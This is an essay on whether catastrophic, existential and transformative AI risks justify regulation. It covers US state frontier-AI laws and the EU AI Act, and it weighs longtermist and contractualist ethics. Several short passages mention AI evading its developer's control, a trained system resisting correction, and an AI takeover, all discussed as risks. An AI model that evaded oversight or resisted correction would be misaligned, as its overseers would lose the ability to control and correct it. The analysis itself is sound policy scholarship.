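# Justifying AI regulation by long-term, catastrophic and transformative risks

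## The risks and the regulation in question

Arguments for regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rest on several grounds. Some concern harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination in hiring and lending, breaches of privacy, and fraud. Others concern harms that have not happened yet: a disaster that kills many people at once, the loss of humanity's long-term future, or a change in society as deep as the industrial revolution. For years, mainly philosophers and a few research institutes discussed these possible harms, but legislation now addresses them too. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on "catastrophic risk" from AI since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of models that carry "systemic risk".

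Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as any now in use. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain how such systems differ from older, task-specific ones. A task-specific system, such as one that scores credit applications, learns from examples with known answers and does one job. A general-purpose language model learns by filling in missing words in very large amounts of text, and people can then use the same model for legal drafting, programming or writing children's stories. Statutes usually call the most capable general-purpose models "frontier models".

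### Four kinds of risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large, sudden harm to people or property. There is no agreed threshold for how large the harm must be, so a claim about catastrophic risk is vague unless its author states one.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Shulman and Thornley take this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* and note that it excludes any disaster from which humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. This makes a large difference for nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the existential risk from nuclear war over the same period at about 1 in 1,000, which is fifty times lower.

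Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term applies whether the change is good or bad, so "transformative risk" is shorthand for the harms that might come with it, such as mass unemployment, a concentration of power, or institutions that cannot keep up. People disagree about whether AI will be transformative.

A risk is long-term if much of the harm would fall on people who live long after the decision that caused it. The event itself may happen soon. If humanity died out next year, many philosophers would count the absence of all later generations as a larger part of the loss than the deaths themselves. This idea is central to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. People who aren't longtermists also have reason to fear extinction, however, since it would kill everyone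 now alive.

Three cases help to separate these notions. The first is a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity, or a little over 80 million people. This is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but it falls far short of Shulman and Thornley's threshold for a "global catastrophe", which is at least 5 billion deaths. It is not existential either, unless it sets off a collapse from which societies never recover. AI would not have to be transformative to contribute, because one model that helped one group to engineer a pathogen would be enough.

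If a regime used AI to take control of the world, killed hardly anyone, and could never be removed, this would not be a catastrophe measured by deaths. The takeover would still be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, provided that the regime prevented humanity from becoming what it otherwise could have. Existential risk is therefore not simply the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk. The regime would have to be permanent to qualify, so a tyranny that fell after two thousand years would not count. People living under such a regime could not know whether it would last forever, so calling it an existential catastrophe is always partly a forecast.

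The last case is an economic upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution, compressed into a decade or two. AI that caused this would be transformative by definition. The upheaval would be catastrophic only if it brought sudden, large-scale harm, and existential only if some part of the outcome, such as an extreme concentration of wealth and power, became permanent. It could also leave most people better off. A law designed to prevent disasters would therefore do little about such an upheaval, and evidence that AI will be transformative does not by itself show that it will be dangerous.

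### What the statutes count as catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted on September 29, 2025, set the pattern for the American laws. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI legislation, contains the definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

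- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from other sources, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and lawful activity of the federal government.

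The philosophical literature's threshold of five billion deaths is a hundred million times the statute's figure of 50. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, an earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people. The legislature later settled on 50, and no technical finding determined that number. An industrial accident of moderate size could reach the state law's threshold for "catastrophic risk."

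New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026. A law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), notes that the amendment aligned key terms with California's. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and the three kinds of conduct almost word for word. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

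All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their heavier duties apply only to developers with yearly revenues above $500 million, and the laws differ mainly in what they require of these developers. The Illinois entries below follow the engrossed bill, the text before final passage.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
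| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | None; same disclosure | Yearly from 2028 |
| Filing required before operating | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed yearly |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

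The pandemic meets the definition in these state laws if a frontier model gave expert-level help in making the pathogen, but a natural outbreak does not. The tyranny without mass death mostly falls outside the definition, which requires deaths, injuries or property damage from a single incident and expressly excludes anything that came about through lawful federal activity. The economic upheaval also falls outside it, because lost jobs and lower wages across a whole economy do not arise from a single incident. New York and Illinois add that a fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property. The state laws therefore address sudden harm that investigators could trace to a particular model, but leave out most of what makes existential and transformative risk distinctive.

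The European definition sets no threshold in deaths or money. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These effects must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. Recital 110, part of the act's explanatory preamble, gives examples that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, help with weapons, models that copy themselves, a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, disinformation, discrimination and damage to democratic processes. On this wording the tyranny would very probably count, and a severe economic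 upheaval could be argued to. This breadth makes the definition vague, and a developer cannot tell from the text how large a harm has to be. The act partly compensates by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, has high-impact capabilities.

Both approaches use computing power to decide which models to cover. Wang and colleagues object that computing power, though easy to define and measure, is often a poor proxy for harm, which depends on how people use a model. They argue that rules for general-purpose models therefore become "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and they would regulate uses and impacts instead. The objection is strong for discrimination or bad legal advice, where sectoral rules already exist and harm depends heavily on context. It is weaker for a model that evades its developer's control, because that harm may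 arise before anyone has put the model to a particular use. British policy once went further in the direction Wang and colleagues favour. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that in 2022 the government told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks" and to regulate the use of AI instead of the technology. Ministers later promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it had not arrived when the paper was written.

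None of the American texts appeals to future generations. The California legislature's findings range from innovation and public trust to "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", and every harm they list would fall on people now alive. New York's ten findings are similar, and the engrossed Illinois bill has none. In the European act, neither the definition of systemic risk nor recital 110 refers to people not yet born. Findings are not a full record of motives, and some who campaigned for these laws may have had the far future in mind, but the legislatures did not need that justification to act, or at least did not state it.

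Federal law has not yet changed any of this. The past year's main attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026. It would cover developers who train models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would originally have barred new state requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and that Trahan has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. A federal law that does touch AI, described in AP's *Trump signs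 bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, deals with energy permits and the power supply of data centres. After the midterm elections, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress.

### Kinds of regulation, from light to heavy

"Regulation" is as broad a term as "catastrophe". The main options, roughly from least to most burdensome for developers, are disclosure, audits, liability, licensing, limits on release, and a pause.

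Disclosure rules require a developer to publish or report information but leave it free to build and sell what it likes. SB 53 consists mostly of such rules. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, issue a transparency report with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false statements about any of this. Complying takes staff time, creates some legal exposure, and reduces secrecy somewhat, though the act limits this loss of secrecy by allowing redactions.

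The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed form, requires independent audits of developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, must have access to unredacted documents, and writes a report that the developer publishes with redactions. The auditor examines whether the developer has met the act's requirements, including compliance with its own published framework, so a developer with a weak framework could in principle pass.

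Liability makes the developer pay for harm afterwards. It is hard to place in the order because it costs a company little unless something goes wrong, in which case it could ruin the company. The new state laws add hardly any liability. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates no right for injured people to sue, although it leaves existing law unchanged. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a missing report or a breach of the developer's own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold of $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

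Licensing shifts the burden to the time before any harm, because the developer must first obtain permission from a public body that decides whether the model or the company is safe enough. New York's act comes close in form, since it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But that statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, which amounts to registration, and the act sets no safety standard for applicants to meet.

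Limits on release go further and forbid certain models, or certain ways of distributing them, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with enough hardware run the model). A pause stops development itself, for everyone or above some level of capability. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support in the United States for ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It also mentions that a newly elected House member called for a pause on AI development.

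A reason to require disclosure may not justify a pause. The California and New York findings both list medicine and wildfire forecasting among the expected benefits of AI, and a pause would delay those benefits while a reporting duty would hardly affect them. The two measures also require different evidence. Ignorance about a risk is a reason to require reports, because reports reduce ignorance, but it weakens the case for halting an industry. A reason for a pause may also fail to support disclosure. Someone who thinks extinction is likely might favour a pause and regard published frameworks as useless, or even harmful because they give false comfort.

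### The argument in five premises

Most arguments for regulation on these grounds have the same skeleton, whatever risk and whatever measure they concern:

1. Advanced AI could cause harm of the kind in question.
2. The chance of that harm is high enough to act on.
3. By a stated decision rule, the harm avoided outweighs the cost of the regulation.
4. The regulation would lower the risk.
5. The state may impose it.

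The conclusion is that the state should impose it.

The decision rule people most often use to support premise 3 is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost $5 billion. The expected loss is 0.01 × $5 billion, or $50 million a year, even though the loss in most years is zero. A safety regulation that halves the chance reduces the expected loss by $25 million a year, so it passes the test if it costs $20 million a year. If the chance had started at 0.5%, halving it would save only $12.5 million a year, and the same regulation would fail.

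In general, a measure passes if (*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of the harm without the measure, *q* the probability with it, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of the measure. The first premise concerns *L*, the second *p*, the third the comparison as a whole, and the fourth the gap between *p* and *q*. The choice of loss matters so much because if *L* includes the value of all the people who might ever live, almost any reduction in risk justifies almost any cost. Shulman and Thornley criticize one longtermist argument for government action because it "overshoots" in this way, and they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis for people now alive already supports much more spending on prevention. A precautionary or worst-case rule, by contrast, needs no exact value for *p*, but its defenders must explain why it would not forbid too much.

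Support for premise 1 comes partly from misuse, as with weapons, and partly from the way developers train AI. Developers reward a system for results, and it may acquire a different goal from the one they intended. Shulman and Thornley cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When the researchers moved the coin, the model could still navigate the stage but kept going right. This is harmless in a game, but the worry is that a much more capable system could pursue a mistaken goal and have reason to resist correction. The experiment alone does not establish that inference.

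Premise 2 usually depends on a chain of estimates. For example, Ord's 10% estimate of existential risk from AI over a century is the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. A critic can accept one factor and reject the other. The three state laws instead require a risk to be "foreseeable and material", without giving a percentage.

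Premise 4 fails if developers would take the same precautions anyway, or if the rule misses the source of the danger. Wang and colleagues think rules based on computing power miss it. Shulman and Thornley, however, point to a "winner's curse". Other things being equal, the developer most likely to release a dangerous system is the one who most underestimates the danger. If that is right, the caution of the average company offers little protection, and a rule that binds every company could help even if most already behave well. Premise 5 concerns authority, since even a measure with large expected benefits may lack legitimacy if its justification depends on a moral view that most citizens reject. For example, many reject the claim that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed.

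The argument is valid only if "harm" and "regulation" keep the same meaning throughout, and their meanings can easily shift. An advocate might support the first two premises with evidence about incidents that could kill fifty people, but count the loss of all future generations as the harm in the third. The advocate might then rely on the modest effects of disclosure for the fourth premise, but conclude in favour of a pause. Opponents make the same mistake when they show that extinction is improbable and conclude that a duty to report cyberattacks has no basis.

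## What is owed to future generations

The size of the loss *L* in the argument for regulation depends on whose losses count. If only people now alive count, human extinction would cost about 8 billion lives. If everyone who would otherwise have lived later counts too, the loss could be thousands or even trillions of times larger. Longtermists defend the second way of counting with an argument in four steps:

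1. People's lives matter equally, whenever they live.
2. There could be very many people in the future.
3. An existential catastrophe would prevent those lives or make them much worse.
4. So even a very small cut in the probability of such a catastrophe has enormous expected value.

### Small probabilities and very large populations

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) quantify the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Their benchmark is distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate how many lives society would save in expectation by spending $100 on preventing an existential catastrophe.

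What we owe future generations depends heavily on how many people there will be. If civilization stays on Earth, lasts a million years like a typical mammal species, and supports 10 billion lives per century, the total is 10^14, or 100 trillion. If it spreads through the solar system, the total is about 10^27, and if it fills the Milky Way with conscious digital minds, about 10^45. Greaves and MacAskill do not predict any of these futures, but the largest ones account for most of the expected number of future people even when they are very unlikely. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by 100. Their main estimate is 10^24, but they also test the argument with 10^18 and 10^14, the last of which assumes no space settlement and no digital minds.

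In their AI example, they put the chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century, well below the 1% to 10% that they take from expert judgment. They assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The spending then lowers the risk by 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. With 10^14 future lives, that saves an expected billion lives, or 100 for every $100. Their results for three kinds of spending, in expected lives saved per $100, are as follows.

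| Expected number of future lives | Detecting asteroids | Preparing for pandemics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 300,000 | 200 million | 1 trillion |
| 10^18 | 0.3 | 200 | 1 million |
| 10^14 | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 100 |

With the smallest population estimate, asteroid detection saves far fewer lives per $100 than the 0.025 saved by bednets, and pandemic preparation saves slightly fewer. Only AI safety still saves more, but it has the weakest evidence. NASA's past survey provides data on the cost and results of asteroid detection, whereas Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI, so the 1% figure is a judgment. If the risk were only 0.001% and the spending removed only 0.001% of it, $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than bednets would. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious.

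By their own AI figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety would save an expected 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, while the same sum spent on bednets would save 250,000. AI safety therefore comes out ahead of one of the best charities only if future people are counted. But governments rarely require a policy to outperform the best charities, and $12,500 per life is cheap by the standards of safety policy in rich countries.

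An older calculation bears on regulation that would slow AI down. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what humanity loses by settling space later. If every star in our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10 billion people, each second of delay would cost more than ten trillion potential lives. This seems to favour the fastest possible technological progress. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay loses only a small part of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, and Bostrom accordingly concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. (Longtermists now mostly use his title phrase for the cost of never expanding, as the wiki article *Astronomical waste* notes.)

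By the same ratio, a ten-year pause on AI would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by 1 in 100 million. That is a very weak condition, but this reasoning assumes that the pause would not raise the risk in some other way, for instance by giving less careful developers the lead. It also assumes that lower risk now would still make a difference in the far future, which is a separate empirical question.

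Greaves and MacAskill think the weakest points of their case are the cost-effectiveness figures, our ignorance about distant effects, and the reliance on small probabilities of huge benefits. The moral premises are also open to challenge.

### Harming people and preventing them from existing

Step 3 combines two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that it is bad to make the lives of future people worse, as a permanent dictatorship would. The second is that it is bad if people who could have lived never do, as would happen after extinction. Almost everyone accepts the first claim, but far fewer accept that an absence of future lives is a loss of the same kind.

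On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Never being born therefore harms nobody, and extinction is bad chiefly because of the loss to the people it kills. Bostrom, writing when the world had about six billion people, put this loss at roughly 40 years of life per person and compared its scale to that of world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who holds this view would therefore treat extinction risk as one very important problem among several.

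Such a person might also want advanced AI sooner. Bostrom points out that if there is even a 1% chance that new technology will let people now alive live enormously longer, delay could deprive them of that chance. A person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk that people die of old age while waiting against the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe. A utilitarian who counts all possible lives would always choose safety. The two could therefore disagree about whether to impose a pause even if they agreed on all the facts about it.

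The person-affecting view fits common judgments about having children. A couple who decide not to have a child who would have been happy have wronged nobody, and few people think they have made the world worse. The rival view, that a world is better if its total welfare is higher, leads to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with welfare of 80 each have a total of 800 billion. A trillion people with welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 1 trillion, so on this view theirs would be the better world.

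The philosopher John Broome has pressed a problem for the view that adding happy lives is neutral. Suppose a certain child does not exist in one world, has a decent life in a second, and has an excellent life in a third. If adding the child is neutral either way, the second and third worlds are each exactly as good as the first, and so as good as each other. Yet the excellent life is better for the child than the decent one. A defender can reply that worlds with and without the child are incomparable rather than equally good. But it is then unclear how a government should choose between policies that lead to populations of different sizes, including every policy on extinction.

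Parfit's non-identity problem, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), challenges even the claim that it is bad to harm future people. Small differences in when people meet and conceive change which sperm fertilizes which egg, and therefore who is born. Suppose that a government allows a use of AI that gradually leads to a permanent surveillance state. A ban would have changed people's careers, journeys and marriages, so probably nobody alive two hundred years later would have been born if the government had imposed one. A citizen of the surveillance state whose life is restricted but worth living cannot say that the government made her worse off, because she would not otherwise have existed. On a strict person-affecting view, the government has harmed nobody in her generation.

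Many philosophers take this as a reason to revise the strict view. One revision is to compare the people who would live in two hundred years under one policy with those who would live then under the other, even if they are different people. Another is to say that people have a claim to certain basic conditions, such as freedom from domination, which a policy can violate even if no alternative would have been better for them. Greaves and MacAskill add that almost all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, whose identities also depend on climate policy. Using the non-identity problem to dismiss duties to future people therefore risks dismissing most of the case for climate policy too. The problem also has little force in the near term, because a law passed now cannot change the identity of someone already born, such as a ten-year-old who will be ninety in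 2106.

The case for regulation against lasting damage can rest on harm to people who will exist. Greaves and MacAskill use this point to keep their AI example independent of the debate about possible people. They argue that if a dictator or a superintelligent AI system took permanent control, a large population would exist either way, and safety work would affect how well its members lived. This argument works for a dictator who rules over humans, but it is less secure for an AI takeover, because the later population might consist almost entirely of digital minds. If these minds were not conscious, the takeover would be equivalent to extinction in terms of welfare, and its importance would again depend on the value of lives that never happen. If they were conscious, one would have to compare their welfare with that of the humans who would otherwise have lived, and nobody knows how to do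 that.

The difference affects what a law should cover. Someone who counts only harm to people who will exist has a reason to support rules against entrenched power, such as limits on state surveillance or on one group's exclusive control of the most capable systems. The laws on catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois mostly don't address entrenched power. The same person would see little difference between an engineered pathogen that killed everyone and one that killed 99% of humanity. For a longtermist, the survival of the last 1% could matter more than all the deaths, because the survivors might rebuild.

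### Whether later lives count for less

Governments routinely give future benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today counts for as much as about 370 deaths in 200 years (1.03^200 ≈ 370), or about 2.6 million in 500 years. If the population stayed constant, an endless series of years starting now would count for only about as much as 34 years at full weight, so it would hardly matter whether civilization lasted a thousand years or a billion.

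But much of the usual case for discounting does not conflict with step 1. In the standard formula, the discount rate is δ + η*g*, where *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, η describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is pure time preference, a discount for lateness alone. If *g* is 2% and η is 1.5, the rate is 3% even when δ is zero. Growth is a good reason to discount money, since an extra dollar will do less for richer descendants, but their wealth does not make their deaths matter less. Another common reason for discounting is that humanity may die out before the benefits arrive. Greaves and MacAskill already allow for this by using the expected number of future people, so a further discount for extinction would count the same risk twice.

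Only pure time preference contradicts step 1, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument would fail with even a modest positive rate. They cite a near-universal consensus among moral philosophers that the rate should be zero. Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of specialists on discounting favoured a rate of zero.

The main argument against pure time preference is that a person's date of birth is morally irrelevant. A child poisoned by buried waste in 200 years will suffer as much as a child poisoned by it today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a company could justify 300 such deaths in 200 years to save one life now.

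The arguments for giving later lives less weight are more varied. Some philosophers think we may care more about our contemporaries than about people in the far future, much as we may care more about our own families. This might justify giving later people somewhat less weight, but it would hardly justify reducing that weight by 3% every year, since people born in 400 years are not much more distant from us than people born in 300. Some economists warn that without time preference each generation would have to save an enormous share of its income for its many successors. A limit on how much one generation must sacrifice would solve this without implying that later deaths matter less. Giving later lives full weight also creates a puzzle, because if invested money grows, a health ministry can always save more lives by waiting another year to spend its budget. This puzzle has little force when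 the danger may arrive before the money is spent.

Bostrom thought his conclusion could survive some discounting. Whether it does depends on the discount rate and on how soon very large populations appear. If people filled the solar system within 1,000 years, at 10^19 lives per century, a century of those lives would still count for about 5 × 10^14 lives today at a rate of 1% a year, but for only about 1.5 million at 3%.

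### Duties that do not depend on total welfare

Many people who reject judging policies by adding up welfare still believe that each generation owes something to later ones. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), held that each generation must pass on enough capital, knowledge and sound institutions for the next to live in a just society. The duty to save more ends once just institutions are secure. A legislature that accepted this view would have to act against uses of AI that could destroy free elections or independent courts, and it would not need to estimate the future population first. It would not have to accept large losses now for a tiny chance of a larger future. It is less clear whether the duty forbids extinction, because a duty to hand something on seems to assume that someone will receive it.

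In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord takes up Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. About 10,000 generations have built up what we have, and since we cannot benefit them in return, we can honour what we owe them only by passing their work on. This makes extinction worse than the sum of the deaths, even if possible people have no claims, because the generation that let it happen would have failed its predecessors. The argument is a reason for governments to give extra priority to extinction risks from AI. But it does not establish how much money a given reduction in risk is worth, so a legislature could not use it to decide whether yearly audits are worth their cost. The inheritance also includes science and invention, which a permanent ban on AI would partly abandon.

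Greaves and MacAskill argue that people who are not utilitarians should also accept their conclusion. They say that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral prohibition applies. They accept that there may be a limit to what morality can demand, but think that rich societies are nowhere near it.

Contractualists have a reason to resist this. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may object to a principle only because of how it would affect them personally. These objections must be compared one at a time, so a hundred people's headaches cannot together outweigh one person's death.

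*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) applies this idea to AI. A philanthropist can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would lower the risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from 1 in a million to 5 in 10 million. This would save 50 lives in expectation, so anyone who adds up benefits across people would fund the research. But each patient will die without the treatment, while each citizen faces only an extra 1 in 2 million risk of death without the research. When claims are compared one at a time, each patient therefore has a much stronger claim than any citizen.

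Curran argues that the philanthropist cannot justify the patients' deaths by pointing to fifty others who will die without the research, because an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million people or none. If the risks were independent, as they are with many diseases, Curran thinks it would be correct to say that fifty people will die, whoever they turn out to be, and that each has as strong a claim as a patient. The argument grants future people the same standing as present people and leaves the non-identity problem aside.

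This reasoning also seems to rule out ordinary disaster prevention. Curran considers this problem in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, using the example of a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of 10 million people. A government that ignored the volcano to save one patient would seem to be making a serious mistake. She answers that governments run whole programmes against natural disasters and can reasonably expect these programmes to save lives over time. She doubts that anyone can expect this of projects against far-future catastrophes, because each project changes the odds so little. She admits that this answer is incomplete, because a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives still generates weaker claims than a certain rescue, and a useless project could gain approval by being added to a useful programme.

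Greaves and MacAskill object that this kind of contractualism would also rule out other plausible duties. For example, a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could barely change any other person's prospects, yet may have had a duty to fight. But they concede that none of their examples involves leaving many identified people to die, as Curran's case does.

Whether a contractualist could accept an AI law depends largely on how much it lowers the risk and who bears the burden. If a treaty could cut a 10% risk of catastrophe to 5%, each person's claim to its protection would be far stronger than the claims in Curran's example. A reporting duty leaves nobody to die, and the main objection to it would be a company's cost of compliance. A contractualist could therefore accept disclosure and audits even for small gains in safety. A long pause would be harder to justify to patients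 who need a drug that AI might have helped to find. On this view, only people who exist at some time can object to extinction, so the number of people who would never be born adds nothing to the case for preventing it.

### Future generations in law

Some philosophers deny that people who do not yet exist can have rights. Annette Baier, quoted on the podcast *The Minefield*, answered that future people differ from us only in how little we know about them, and that neither our ignorance nor their absence prevents us from recognizing their rights. The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations take a similar position. Legal and human rights experts adopted them in February 2023 as an interpretation of existing law, but they do not bind any state. They cover generations that do not yet exist but will. They also state that they recognize no right of an embryo or foetus to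 be born and no obligation to give birth.

On this approach, a state should prevent uses of AI that would foreseeably deprive later people of their liberty or livelihood. A right to come into existence is much harder to derive, so the Principles offer little support for treating extinction as the loss of 10^14 or more lives.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. A government could cite its references to the needs and interests of future generations to support long-range impact assessments of AI. But the declaration is a political commitment that creates no enforceable duties, so it does not oblige any country to license developers or restrict models.

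The declaration grew out of "Our Common Agenda", a programme by the UN Secretary-General that had already drawn criticism. In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach warned that investors in AI could promote concern about distant risks to deflect rules on present harms. They also asked who would decide how much people should give up today, and for which speculative threats. The warning about motives is a good reason to check whether a law that appeals to the far future leaves present harms unregulated, but it does not show that any premise of the longtermist argument is false.

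Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further than either document in March 2021, when it held part of the country's climate act unconstitutional. The act set emissions targets up to 2030 but did not adequately regulate the reductions after that. The court reasoned that Germany would use up most of its remaining emissions budget by 2030, and that the state would then have to drastically restrict almost every kind of freedom. It relied on the fundamental rights of the complainants, some of them young, who could expect to live through those restrictions. It held that unborn people do not yet have such rights, although Article 20a of the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind.

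One could argue similarly that weak AI rules now could make harsh ones unavoidable later. If dangerous models became freely available, for example, a government might see no alternative to monitoring everyone who owned powerful computers. On this argument, young people could object to the weak rules as a threat to their own future freedom. But the German court could rely on a published estimate of how much carbon dioxide the country could still emit, and no comparable figure exists for AI. Article 20a does not mention political institutions either. Even if a court accepted the analogy, it would probably require a legislature to plan ahead but let it choose between audits, licences and limits on release, as the German court let the legislature decide how to cut emissions.

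## Whether lower AI risk today would improve the far future

Even if future people count as much as people now alive, an AI law that makes an existential catastrophe less likely this century might do little for the far future. Humanity could survive AI and then die out in the next century from some other cause. The law's value therefore depends on how long humanity would survive afterward.

### The value of surviving one century

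The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and again in *High risk, low reward* (2023), worked out this objection with a model that he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It has three assumptions. Each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, each century carries the same risk *r* of an existential catastrophe, and every such catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is then (1 − *r*)^*i*, and the expected value of the future is

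*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, this comes to 4*v*, so the whole future is worth only four centuries in expectation.

Suppose a law cuts this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* for the century itself plus an expected *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later centuries, or *v*/*r* in total. The law therefore adds an expected value of *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

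If the risk is the same in every century, a law that halves this century's risk adds half a century of value, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, the law raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. At 2%, it raises the chance by only one point, but survival is worth 50 centuries. Even a law that removed this century's risk altogether would add only one century.

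On this model, the longtermist case for regulating AI does not get stronger as the danger grows, though many people assume it does. A higher risk does not change the value of removing a given fraction of it, and it reduces the value of removing a given number of percentage points. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2% in every century, but only about six months if it is 20%.

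Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If a law halved the risk in every century from now on, it would add only five centuries at a starting risk of 20%. Later centuries might also be worth more than this one, because they have more people or happier ones. If the *N*th century is worth *N* times as much as this one, halving this century's 20% risk adds 2.5*v*. If it is worth *N*² times as much, the gain is 22.5*v*, and with *N*³ it is about 300*v*. The last case roughly describes a civilization that spreads through space in every direction at a constant speed. Thorstad doubts that this will happen soon enough to matter, and notes that demographers expect the human population to shrink.

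### Reasons to expect safer centuries

The objection loses most of its force if the risk is high now but will soon fall. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose that the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then drops to *s* for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* now adds

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

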